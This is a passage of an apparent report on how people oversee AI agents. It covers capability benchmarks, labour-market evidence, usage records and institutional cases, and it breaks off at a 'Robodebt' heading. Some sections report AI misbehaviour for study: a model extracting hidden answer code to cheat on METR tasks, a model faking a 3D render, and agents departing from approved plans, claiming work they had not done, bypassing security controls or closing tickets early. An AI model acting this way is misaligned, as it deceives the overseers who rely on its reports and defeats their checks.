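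The best-tested of these ideas is to add a delay or an extra step before people see the AI's advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard asked 199 people to make meals healthier with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to wait for its advice, ask for it, or make their own choice first. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away, but they still accepted many. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason to leave such steps out.

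*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that giving people feedback on their own thinking reduced how much they left to an AI assistant. Short experiments cannot show whether such effects last for months in people who approve hundreds of actions a day.

The evidence on rotation and unaided practice is less encouraging. The Polish centres were in effect already using rotation, because whether the AI was on depended on the date, and the doctors did almost half their examinations without it. If AI caused the fall in detection, frequent practice without it did not prevent the fall. Supporters of rotation can reply that in the examinations without AI, nobody checked the doctors' performance or told them what they had missed. The Norwegian results also leave open the possibility that longer periods without AI would work better.

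An employer could test whether supervision is working by planting errors for supervisors to catch. If ten errors were planted, a supervisor who normally catches half of all errors would catch nine or more about 1% of the time, while one who normally catches 90% would do so about 74% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and is subject to Goodhart's law. Supervisors could learn to recognise the planted errors and still miss the real ones.

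Friction also takes up time that the employer hoped to save by using AI. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, suggest matching the amount of oversight to the task. An agent could draft an email freely but would face stricter checks before deleting a database or sending a payment, because those actions are hard to reverse. They also want agents to question unclear instructions instead of passing them on to other agents. Their framework needs an estimate of how many agents one person can reliably supervise, which they say researchers still have to establish for each kind of work.

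## Measurements of how much work AI can do and does

The number of AI agents each person has to supervise depends on how much work employers give to AI, which may be far less than AI could do. An insurer whose software could write 90 of every 100 letters might use it for only 20, and might still employ as many clerks as before because they now spend longer on the phone with customers. Researchers measure what AI can do by testing it, what firms use it for by surveying them, and what happens to jobs by studying payroll records. A rise in one of these measures is weak evidence of a rise in the others.

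### How long a task AI can complete

The best-known measure of capability is the *50% time horizon*, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and then runs an AI agent on the same tasks. The horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent would be expected to complete half the time. In simplified form, the agent's chance of completing a task is

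1 / (1 + (t / H)^b),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the horizon and *b* is how quickly the agent's success falls as tasks get longer. If *H* is two hours and *b* is 1, the agent completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks, but its success rate varies widely from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

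The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, mostly with small changes. In May, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

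This may be because researchers need tasks long enough for an agent to fail often if they are to find the task length at which it fails half the time. Suppose an agent completes 90% of one-hour tasks, and the longest tasks in the set are 25 tasks that each take a person four hours. The researchers then have to extend the curve of success rate against task length far beyond anything they tested.

| Four-hour tasks completed | Estimated 50% time horizon |
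|---|---|
| 19 of 25 | 18 hours |
| 20 of 25 | 43 hours |
| 21 of 25 | 285 hours |

A single extra success can change the estimate from about one working week to seven. Cheating can also change it. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts.

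A time horizon that doubles at a steady rate also need not mean that AI ability is improving at a steady rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

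METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. The people whose completion times set each task's length were new to the task, so a "two-hour task" might take someone who knew the project much less time. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work was judged as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

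In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data to argue that horizons on real work are far shorter than forecasters have extrapolated, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Five months earlier, a rival company's model had passed a horizon of 16 hours on METR's tasks. Some of this difference may come from what researchers choose to delegate, since people who trust an agent more will probably give it harder tasks. But OpenAI's figure is more informative than METR's for an employer, who cares about how agents perform on the work it has.

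*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, describes METR's attempt to include longer and more open-ended work in its measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that required judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. If this weakness lasts, employers will have a practical reason to keep people in charge of deciding what is worth doing.

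### Tests that use paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on work closer to what a client would pay for. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects are worth more than $140,000 in total and took people over 6,000 hours. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files and has to deliver the finished project. Human evaluators then compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The *automation rate* is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

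The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, which co-developed the index. In the 10 November ranking, Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%, according to the Dutch news article *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026). AI did best at sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports and organising data. It had most trouble with projects whose many files must fit together, such as a 3D model of a house that has to be right from every side.

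The Center for AI Safety says that the score is doubling every three months. One more doubling would take it to 83%, and a second would take it past 100%. Average quality is a more useful measure of the speed of progress. It can be estimated from the score by assuming that the quality of a model's work varies from project to project along a bell curve and that evaluators accept everything above a fixed standard. A score of 2.5% then means that the average project falls 2.0 standard deviations short of the standard. At 15.8% the shortfall is 1.0, and at 41.3% it is 0.2. Average quality would have risen by about 1.0 standard deviations between October and July and by 0.8 in the next four months. Improvement would still have sped up, but by less than the rise in scores did.

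This distinction may also explain why the index seems to disagree with *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026). They had experienced workers rate AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks, collecting more than 60,000 ratings. They found little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks and mostly saw steady improvement across tasks. Steady improvement can still produce a sudden jump in the number of projects that a client would accept.

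The index relies on people for grading, which is slow and expensive. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, adjusted so that its overall pass rate on earlier models matched the human evaluators'. It ranked newer models in roughly the right order but was far too lenient, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was crude, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. An inspector has to open the 3D file to catch this, and AI systems are still poor at operating such software. This illustrates a weakness in using AI to check AI, since the judge was bad at the same things as the model it was grading.

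Long projects were no harder for AI than short ones. Models failed at some work that takes a professional little time, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore concluded that time horizons are not a suitable measure for this kind of work.

How much clients would save at a score of 41.3% also depends on project prices and the cost of running the AI. The median project cost 200 dollars and the average about 580. In the July tests, Fable 5 had a budget of up to 150 dollars per project. Suppose a client always tries the AI first, spends the full 150 dollars, and hires a freelancer if the result is unacceptable. At a 15.8% success rate, the client avoids an average of 92 dollars in freelancer fees per average-priced project and so loses money. At 41.3%, the client avoids 240 dollars in fees and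 saves money overall. For a 200-dollar project, the client would avoid only 83 dollars, so hiring the freelancer directly would still be cheaper. The client also has to check the AI's work. But most attempts may cost less than the limit, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price than for the previous version.

AI models score much higher on GDPval, a test by OpenAI, than on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's tasks, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet, come from 44 occupations, and experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional in 71% of comparisons, and that by March 2026 GPT-5.4 did so in 83%. GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Most GDPval tasks come with clear instructions and require a single document,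 whereas a freelance project can require dozens of files and several specialised programs.

Brand and Burnham (February 2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both tests and a third, APEX-Agents. They expected models that score better on these tests to be more useful in practice, but thought the tasks were too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over a whole profession. Later results support their caution. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, reported a best score of 12% on another new test. They chose fields where they expect advanced AI to earn the most, such as chip design and biology, and left out government, property and insurance.

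### What firms use AI for

Surveys of AI use give lower numbers than most of these tests, and those numbers are rising more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, about 18% of firms reported using AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. The survey counts firms, most of which are very small, so a café whose owner drafts a menu with a chatbot counts the same as a bank with thousands of AI agents. A firm that already uses AI can also greatly expand its use without changing the figure.

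Individuals have adopted AI much faster than firms have. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Some of them use it at work without their employer's knowledge, so managers may underreport its use in surveys.

Large firms are further ahead in adopting AI agents. In August 2026, the consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of firms with more than a billion dollars in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

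One explanation is that the agents are not yet very useful. Another is that they save money, but rivals save the same amount and all have to cut prices. In the model of over-automation by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, competing firms automate heavily and gain very little. Firms may also have spent money on software before reorganising the work around it. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations, partly because it records what managers believe about their profits. Separating them would require data on how prices and costs changed at firms that adopted agents and at similar firms that did not.

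### Twice the code, but not twice the software

Programming provides the best evidence on productivity, because programmers use AI heavily and their work leaves detailed records. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues found that code output doubled at one firm. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

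These results fit the argument about bottlenecks. Before releasing a program, a company has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what breaks. If writing code took 36% of the total effort and AI made it 2.8 times as fast, the same staff could release 30% more software. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, they could release only 56% more. Further gains would have to come from automating the other steps, which include most of the decisions.

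Higher code output gives companies a motive to move from automating tasks to delegating decisions. A company whose programmers produce twice as much code needs twice as much review, and another AI system may be the cheapest way to provide it. But the figures for releases and downloads do not show whether companies are using AI for review. They are also weak evidence about quality, since a company could use its extra code to make existing programs more reliable. Code output is also only a proxy for useful work, because a programmer can raise it by accepting long-winded code from an agent.

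### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most discussed evidence about employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, first published in 2025. They used monthly records from ADP, which runs payroll for millions of American workers, and ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or assist with. Software developers and customer service agents are near the top, and home health aides are near the bottom.

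They then compared workers of the same age at the same firm in the same month. Suppose a software company stops hiring in 2023 because borrowing has become expensive. If it stops hiring both young programmers and young receptionists, the freeze cancels out of the comparison. If only the number of young programmers falls, the difference counts towards the estimated effect of exposure to AI.

In the study's August 2026 update, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Much of this gap could have come from employers hiring fewer beginners while employment in other jobs grew, so it does not mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs. The update's title begins with "No Widespread Displacement", and the original study found no similar decline among older workers in the same occupations. A likely reason for the age difference is that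 AI can replace what people learn from books more easily than what they learn on the job.

Remote work is an important rival explanation that comparing workers within a firm does not rule out. Most jobs that a language model can help with are done at a computer, so people can also do them from home. Beginners learn a lot by sitting beside experienced colleagues. If those colleagues work from home, beginners are harder to train and firms have less reason to hire them. Remote work spread in 2020, while the employment gap opened after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but firms may have taken a few years to change whom they hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in their original study that the pattern also held in occupations that are hard to do remotely. This makes remote work less convincing as the whole explanation, though it could still account for some of the gap.

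Wu (September 2026) finds no spike in unemployment among graduates, but this and the Stanford result could both be right. Suppose 20 of every 100 young graduates would normally work in the most exposed jobs. A 19% shortfall removes about four of those jobs. If three of the four graduates find other work or stay at university, unemployment rises by only one percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. Those three may still be worse off in ways that unemployment figures don't measure, for instance if one trained as a programmer and now works in a shop.

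### Freelancers and the price of skill

Online freelance work should show the effects of AI early, because clients can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, studied 49,610 freelancers on the platform Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), demand fell by about 7% in the fields most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, work history, profiles and client ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, while hourly rates became more useful. Clients also shifted towards cheaper freelancers.

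This finding matters for the argument that people have influence because institutions need their work. A translator whose client values her experience can refuse a bad contract. If the client thinks any translator with an AI system will do, she has much less power to refuse, even though she still has work. But the finding may have another cause. Freelancers can use a chatbot to polish their profiles, which makes good and bad candidates look more alike. Clients would then pay less attention to profiles, even if skill mattered as much as ever.

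OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, is more optimistic. It found that demand was shifting between kinds of work, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies have an interest in this conclusion, since OpenAI sells AI and Upwork earns money from freelancers. Clients who ask for AI may also have already been planning bigger projects. Even so, the two studies are compatible, because a market can lose small writing jobs while gaining large AI projects, though the people who lose the writing jobs may not be the ones hired for the AI projects.

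Freelance work can fall for reasons other than AI. Welingelichte Kringen reports that the Netherlands had 62,000 fewer self-employed people than a year earlier, and that the number of young self-employed people in creative and language occupations, where AI is strong, fell from 13,000 to 11,000. But the authorities had begun stricter checks on firms that treat employees as self-employed, which explains most of the overall decline. The national statistics office does not say whether AI contributed.

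### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

In February 2026, Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, announced that the company would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. He said AI tools had changed what it takes to run a company. This could be an early example of the hammer company's choice, in which an employer dismisses people because machines can do their work.

It is hard to tell, however, how many of those jobs AI had replaced. Block had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 and hired rapidly during the pandemic, so it might have cut thousands of jobs anyway. Its chief executive also had a reason to attribute the layoffs to AI, since investors are likely to welcome a company that needs fewer people because of AI and to worry about one that hired too many. Or he may have cut jobs that AI could not yet do because he expected it to do them later.

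An outsider could test the claim by checking whether Block handles as many payments and releases as many products as before, which tasks its AI systems now do, and whether it rehires people for the same jobs. They could also compare Block with companies that grew as fast in the pandemic but used less AI. The total number of layoffs that employers attribute to AI would not show any of this, and it would miss employers who leave vacancies unfilled, which seems to be how the gap among young workers arose.

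### Predictions that need more time

One might expect the labour share of income to fall if AI were replacing workers on a large scale. In the third quarter of 2025 it was 53.8% for US businesses outside farming, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began its records in 1947. (Kulveit and colleagues cite a figure of about 60%, which uses a different definition.) But most of the decline since 2000 happened before AI chatbots were available. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions, the growth of very profitable firms that employ few people, and older kinds of automation.

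A stable labour share of income would offer little reassurance, because in Korinek and Suh's example it falls only late in automation. Today's data are consistent with the early part of that path, but also with an economy where some work always remains too complex for machines.

The gap among young workers is more relevant to a prediction by Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, who argue that automating junior jobs can lead to a shortage of experienced workers. Employers do appear to be hiring fewer beginners in exposed jobs, but any resulting shortage would take years to appear. Someone who failed to get a first job at 23 in 2024 would have been an experienced worker by 2034, at 33. If AI can do the senior jobs by then, employers may never notice the shortage, but they could no longer easily replace the AI with people.

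The trap that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe also remains untested, because neither the Stanford update nor the unemployment figures show displacement on the scale it requires. The broader claim that states and companies will neglect people whose work they no longer need is untested too, because they still need nearly everyone's work.

None of these surveys or payroll records can show whether firms that give work to AI also let it make decisions. A firm that uses AI to draft letters for a manager to rewrite counts the same in the Census figures as one that lets AI decide which customers to refuse. Statisticians could separate the two by asking firms whether an AI system made any decision in the past month that nobody reviewed, and how long it would take to return such decisions to people.

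## Usage records of what people and AI companies hand over

AI companies have records of what people ask an AI system to do and how closely they steer it. These records can show more than employer surveys about who makes the decisions. Most of the published records come from Anthropic and concern its Claude models, so the company that sells the product also chooses which figures to release.

### Conversations that could distort a person's judgment

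In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for ones that might lead users to believe something false, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their own values. They call this *situational disempowerment*. It is narrower than gradual disempowerment because it concerns one person's judgment in one situation. Losing a skill is not enough, so a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars does not count as disempowered if her GPS takes her where she wants to go.

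A transcript seldom reveals what a person really values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". The top two levels were roughly as follows:

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate | Severe |
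|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude goes along with a questionable belief | Claude confirms a delusion or invents facts |
| Value judgments | The user regularly asks Claude to settle what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to Claude |
| Actions | The user regularly lets Claude make some important decisions | The user lets Claude make many decisions in many areas of life |

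Opus rated 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, as having a severe risk of distorted beliefs. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe ratings for value judgments and actions were rarer, but each still occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

The risk was concentrated in conversations about people's own lives. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle got at least one moderate or severe rating, compared with under 1% of those about software. The more common problem was that Claude agreed too strongly with what users already suspected, for example that everyday coincidences proved someone was stalking them. It rarely invented facts. It also wrote complete romantic messages for users and told them when to send them. Some users sent these messages and regretted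 it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

The exact rates are uncertain. Opus's ratings were within one level of people's ratings more than 95% of the time, but this test is lenient because it counts a "moderate" rating and a "severe" one as agreement. Severe cases are also so rare that small errors matter a lot. If Opus wrongly rated four in every 10,000 harmless conversations as severe, about half of its severe cases for beliefs would be false alarms. On the other hand, the screening step missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe problems.

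### A rising trend and favourable ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

People may have started relying on Claude more, but a change in which conversations they rate could produce the same trend. Suppose 5 of every 100 rated conversations are risky and another 50 are complaints about wrong answers. If a better model eliminates 40 of those complaints, the same 5 risky conversations make up about 8% of the remaining 60. Personal topics also became more common, but this cannot fully explain the trend, because the risk rose within those topics too.

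Users gave a thumbs up to risky conversations more often than to the average conversation. They did so less often than average when the conversation showed signs that they had already acted against their own values or made a judgment that wasn't their own, probably because those signs often included regret. Users who had come to believe something false still gave high ratings, perhaps because they had not realised it was false. Mitchell and colleagues cite these results as evidence that an interaction can feel helpful while weakening the independence a supervisor needs.

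Ratings also matter for training, so Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's reward models, which imitate human ratings. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and had the reward model choose among them. The chosen answers took over the user's judgment about as often as answers picked at random. This test suggests that training for approval would neither correct the problem nor make it much worse.

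### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript may not show whether someone followed Claude's advice. Suppose two women ask Claude whether to leave their husbands, get the same confident answer and thank it. One then talks to her sister and decides to stay, while the other packs to leave. Their transcripts could be identical. A researcher also can't tell from a transcript what either woman would have done without Claude, since she might have taken equally confident advice from a friend.

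Sharma and colleagues also examined each conversation separately, so someone who asked Claude about one small decision a day for a year might appear in their data as 365 harmless conversations. Researchers would have to follow volunteers for months to find out whether people lose their independence. Ideally, they would randomly assign some volunteers to a version of Claude that helped them reason through such questions without answering them.

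The study therefore gives little direct evidence about a society-wide loss of control. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone before AI systems can do so by themselves. If these teams win work while their human members leave value judgments to AI, the results could drift away from what people want even though a person approves everything.

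### Work done jointly and work handed over whole

Anthropic's Economic Index, published since February 2025, divides conversations into *augmentation*, where a person and Claude work on a task together, and *automation*, where Claude does the task directly. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports that augmentation made up 57% of use in the first edition. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* reports that a year later it made up 53% of conversations in Claude's consumer app, up from 52% in November 2025. These figures do not suggest that people are rushing to hand over whole tasks.

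These records cover only conversations in the app, however. If people began using AI agents for the tasks they wanted to hand over, the conversations left in the app would look more collaborative even if people were delegating more than before. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of use by businesses that connect their own software to Claude as automation, compared with about half of use in the app. The share of joint work then rose slightly among these businesses too, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026).

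Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) also rates, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much each conversation leaves to Claude's judgment. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more to Claude Code for the same kind of task. Producing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork, but a single instruction in Claude Code. Users may still have rewritten the post afterwards, which Anthropic would not see.

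People also stayed more involved in better-paid work. In chat and Cowork, conversations about tasks from the highest-paid third of occupations had about 1.5 times as many rounds as those from the lowest-paid third. This is some evidence that people don't always step back when AI becomes useful, though harder tasks may just take more discussion.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closest to measuring who decides. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

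By this measure, people had kept most of the control over purposes. But the average counts all decisions equally, and a decision about how to do something can also determine the outcome. A landlord might ask an agent for a program that ranks applicants for a flat, without specifying how to rank them. If the agent ranks them by time in their current job, it has made the most important choice. The study also left out sessions that ran without a person present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of use.

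### Approving an agent's actions

jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of an Anthropic study, reports that new users let Claude Code act without asking for permission in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

Users may have stopped approving each action and started watching for trouble instead, which could be a better use of their attention. But the rise in automatic approval may also have occurred because people who trusted the agent from the start were the ones who kept using it. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, adds that manual approval was the default, so part of the rise may reflect users adjusting the product to suit them.

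Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of individual requests for permission. Most requests are harmless, so this does not prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they paid much more attention to the plans than to each step.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers to do coding work and, during each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know what the study was measuring. Anthropic then gave the same commands to an automated check. Its figures imply the following results:

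| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89%. Adding human approval to the automated check would have helped very little, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that it missed. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

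These figures come from the company selling the product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. But the gap is so large that more careful users would probably narrow it but not close it. On 14 August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps.

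Here people have handed over part of the supervision itself, since an AI system now decides which of another AI system's actions to stop. The decision looks reasonable on safety grounds, and Anthropic says that users in business teams who adopted the automated check also completed about 25% more code changes. Users can still switch back, and Anthropic recommends that they review high-stakes changes themselves.

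### Failures that users notice

Supervising an agent's plans well is not enough if the agent departs from them. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and used a language model to find complaints about how an agent had carried out a task. They identified 6,623 failures of 23 types. In 11.5% of these failures, the agent departed from the expected course, for example by quietly doing something other than the plan its user had approved. In another 10.3%, it claimed to have done something it had not.

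One company measured its agent by how quickly it resolved support tickets, and the agent learned to mark tickets as resolved before customers confirmed their problems were fixed. The company could correct this measure because somebody noticed. Such cases made up only 1.9% of the failures. But Reddit posts cannot show how often agents fail, because people post about what annoys them and cannot report failures they never discover.

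Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users. The failures that participants judged most serious, such as an agent bypassing a security control, tended to be those they thought hardest to notice. If that is right, users will mostly learn about an agent's faults from its less serious mistakes. The evidence is thin because only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure, and about half of the ratings came from people who had never experienced the failure they were rating.

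Participants who had experienced a failure considered it less serious than other participants did and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned that such failures are easy to fix. But the researchers recruited frequent users, so people who had stopped using agents after a bad experience would not have taken part.

### AI companies as the furthest case

AI companies probably delegate more to AI than almost anyone else, because they have the best access to the technology and staff who know how to use it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared software in May 2026. This figure doesn't measure who decided what the software should do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the constraint on further progress.

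In September, Anthropic published a more ambitious measure, the R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, on which an AI "leads" a task if it carries it out from start to finish under human supervision, one level above collaborating with people. Claude led less than 1% of this work in February and 26% in August, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. If a researcher gave Claude an experiment, let it do all the work and then examined the result, Claude would presumably count as leading.

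Anthropic does not claim that Claude works with full autonomy, and acknowledges that it used its own models for the ratings. If those models overrate Claude's contribution, the 26% figure is too high. But a constant bias would also have inflated the February figure, so it could not easily explain the rise. Anthropic could test the ratings by asking outside researchers to rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing the models' scores.

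Supervision means less if nobody has time to read the work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many now build tools that show them what the agents are doing. Their position resembles that of a manager with so many subordinates that she can study only a few of their proposals.

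The six-to-one ratio may exaggerate how much work the agents do. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that they spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. If the ratio includes this waiting, the agents worked only about 1.2 hours per employee hour. The waiting also suggests that in August people still made enough of the decisions to delay the agents. A company that wants faster research therefore has a strong incentive to let agents proceed without asking.

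### The research intern and the rejected papers

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the assessment itself and said that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had intervened in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

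An independent test suggests that human direction still matters. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

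Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may harshly judge other approaches to their own question. The models are also older than those behind the companies' latest claims. But the result fits the coding records, in which agents decide how to do the work and people mostly decide what is worth doing. It also fits Anthropic's figures, since an agent could lead a task from start to finish and still produce something its supervisor should reject.

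Rejecting it takes someone who knows the subject as well as those authors did. Business Today reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hiring fell from 27% to 9%. The number of juniors hired may not have fallen as steeply, because a company that tripled its total hiring would have hired as many juniors as before. But hiring has also fallen outside AI companies. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but less hiring. If reduced hiring leads to the shortage of experienced workers that Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia predict, the missing workers will include some who could have recognized when an agent's research was wrong.

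## Case reports of institutions that let machines decide

Staff need authority as well as knowledge to reject a machine's answer. In the best-documented cases of governments and companies delegating serious decisions to machines, the staff closest to the machine either lacked that authority or did not use it. If anyone corrected the errors, it was outsiders.

| Case | What the institution delegated | What it was trying to increase | Who could inspect the system | How long errors lasted | Who reversed them |
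|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Working out who owed money to the state | Money recovered | Officials | Over four years | Courts, after public criticism |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Choosing which claims to check | Fraud found | Officials, who saw a score without reasons | About six years | Journalists, members of parliament and an inquiry |
| Petrol prices, Germany | Setting prices | Profit | Station owners and software suppliers | No error established | Nobody |
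| Uber drivers, Britain and Portugal | Detecting fraud and closing accounts | Fraud stopped | Uber | More than two years in court | An appeal court |
| Lavender, Israel | Listing suspected militants | Targets identified | The army | Unknown | Nobody, as far as is known |

The two government systems were much simpler than today's AI agents. Robodebt used arithmetic that people had written down, and the Dutch model learned which claims looked suspicious but only produced a score. They therefore provide little evidence about machines with learned goals that nobody understands, but better evidence of how an institution treats a machine's output and what it takes to make the institution stop relying on it.

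### Robodebt

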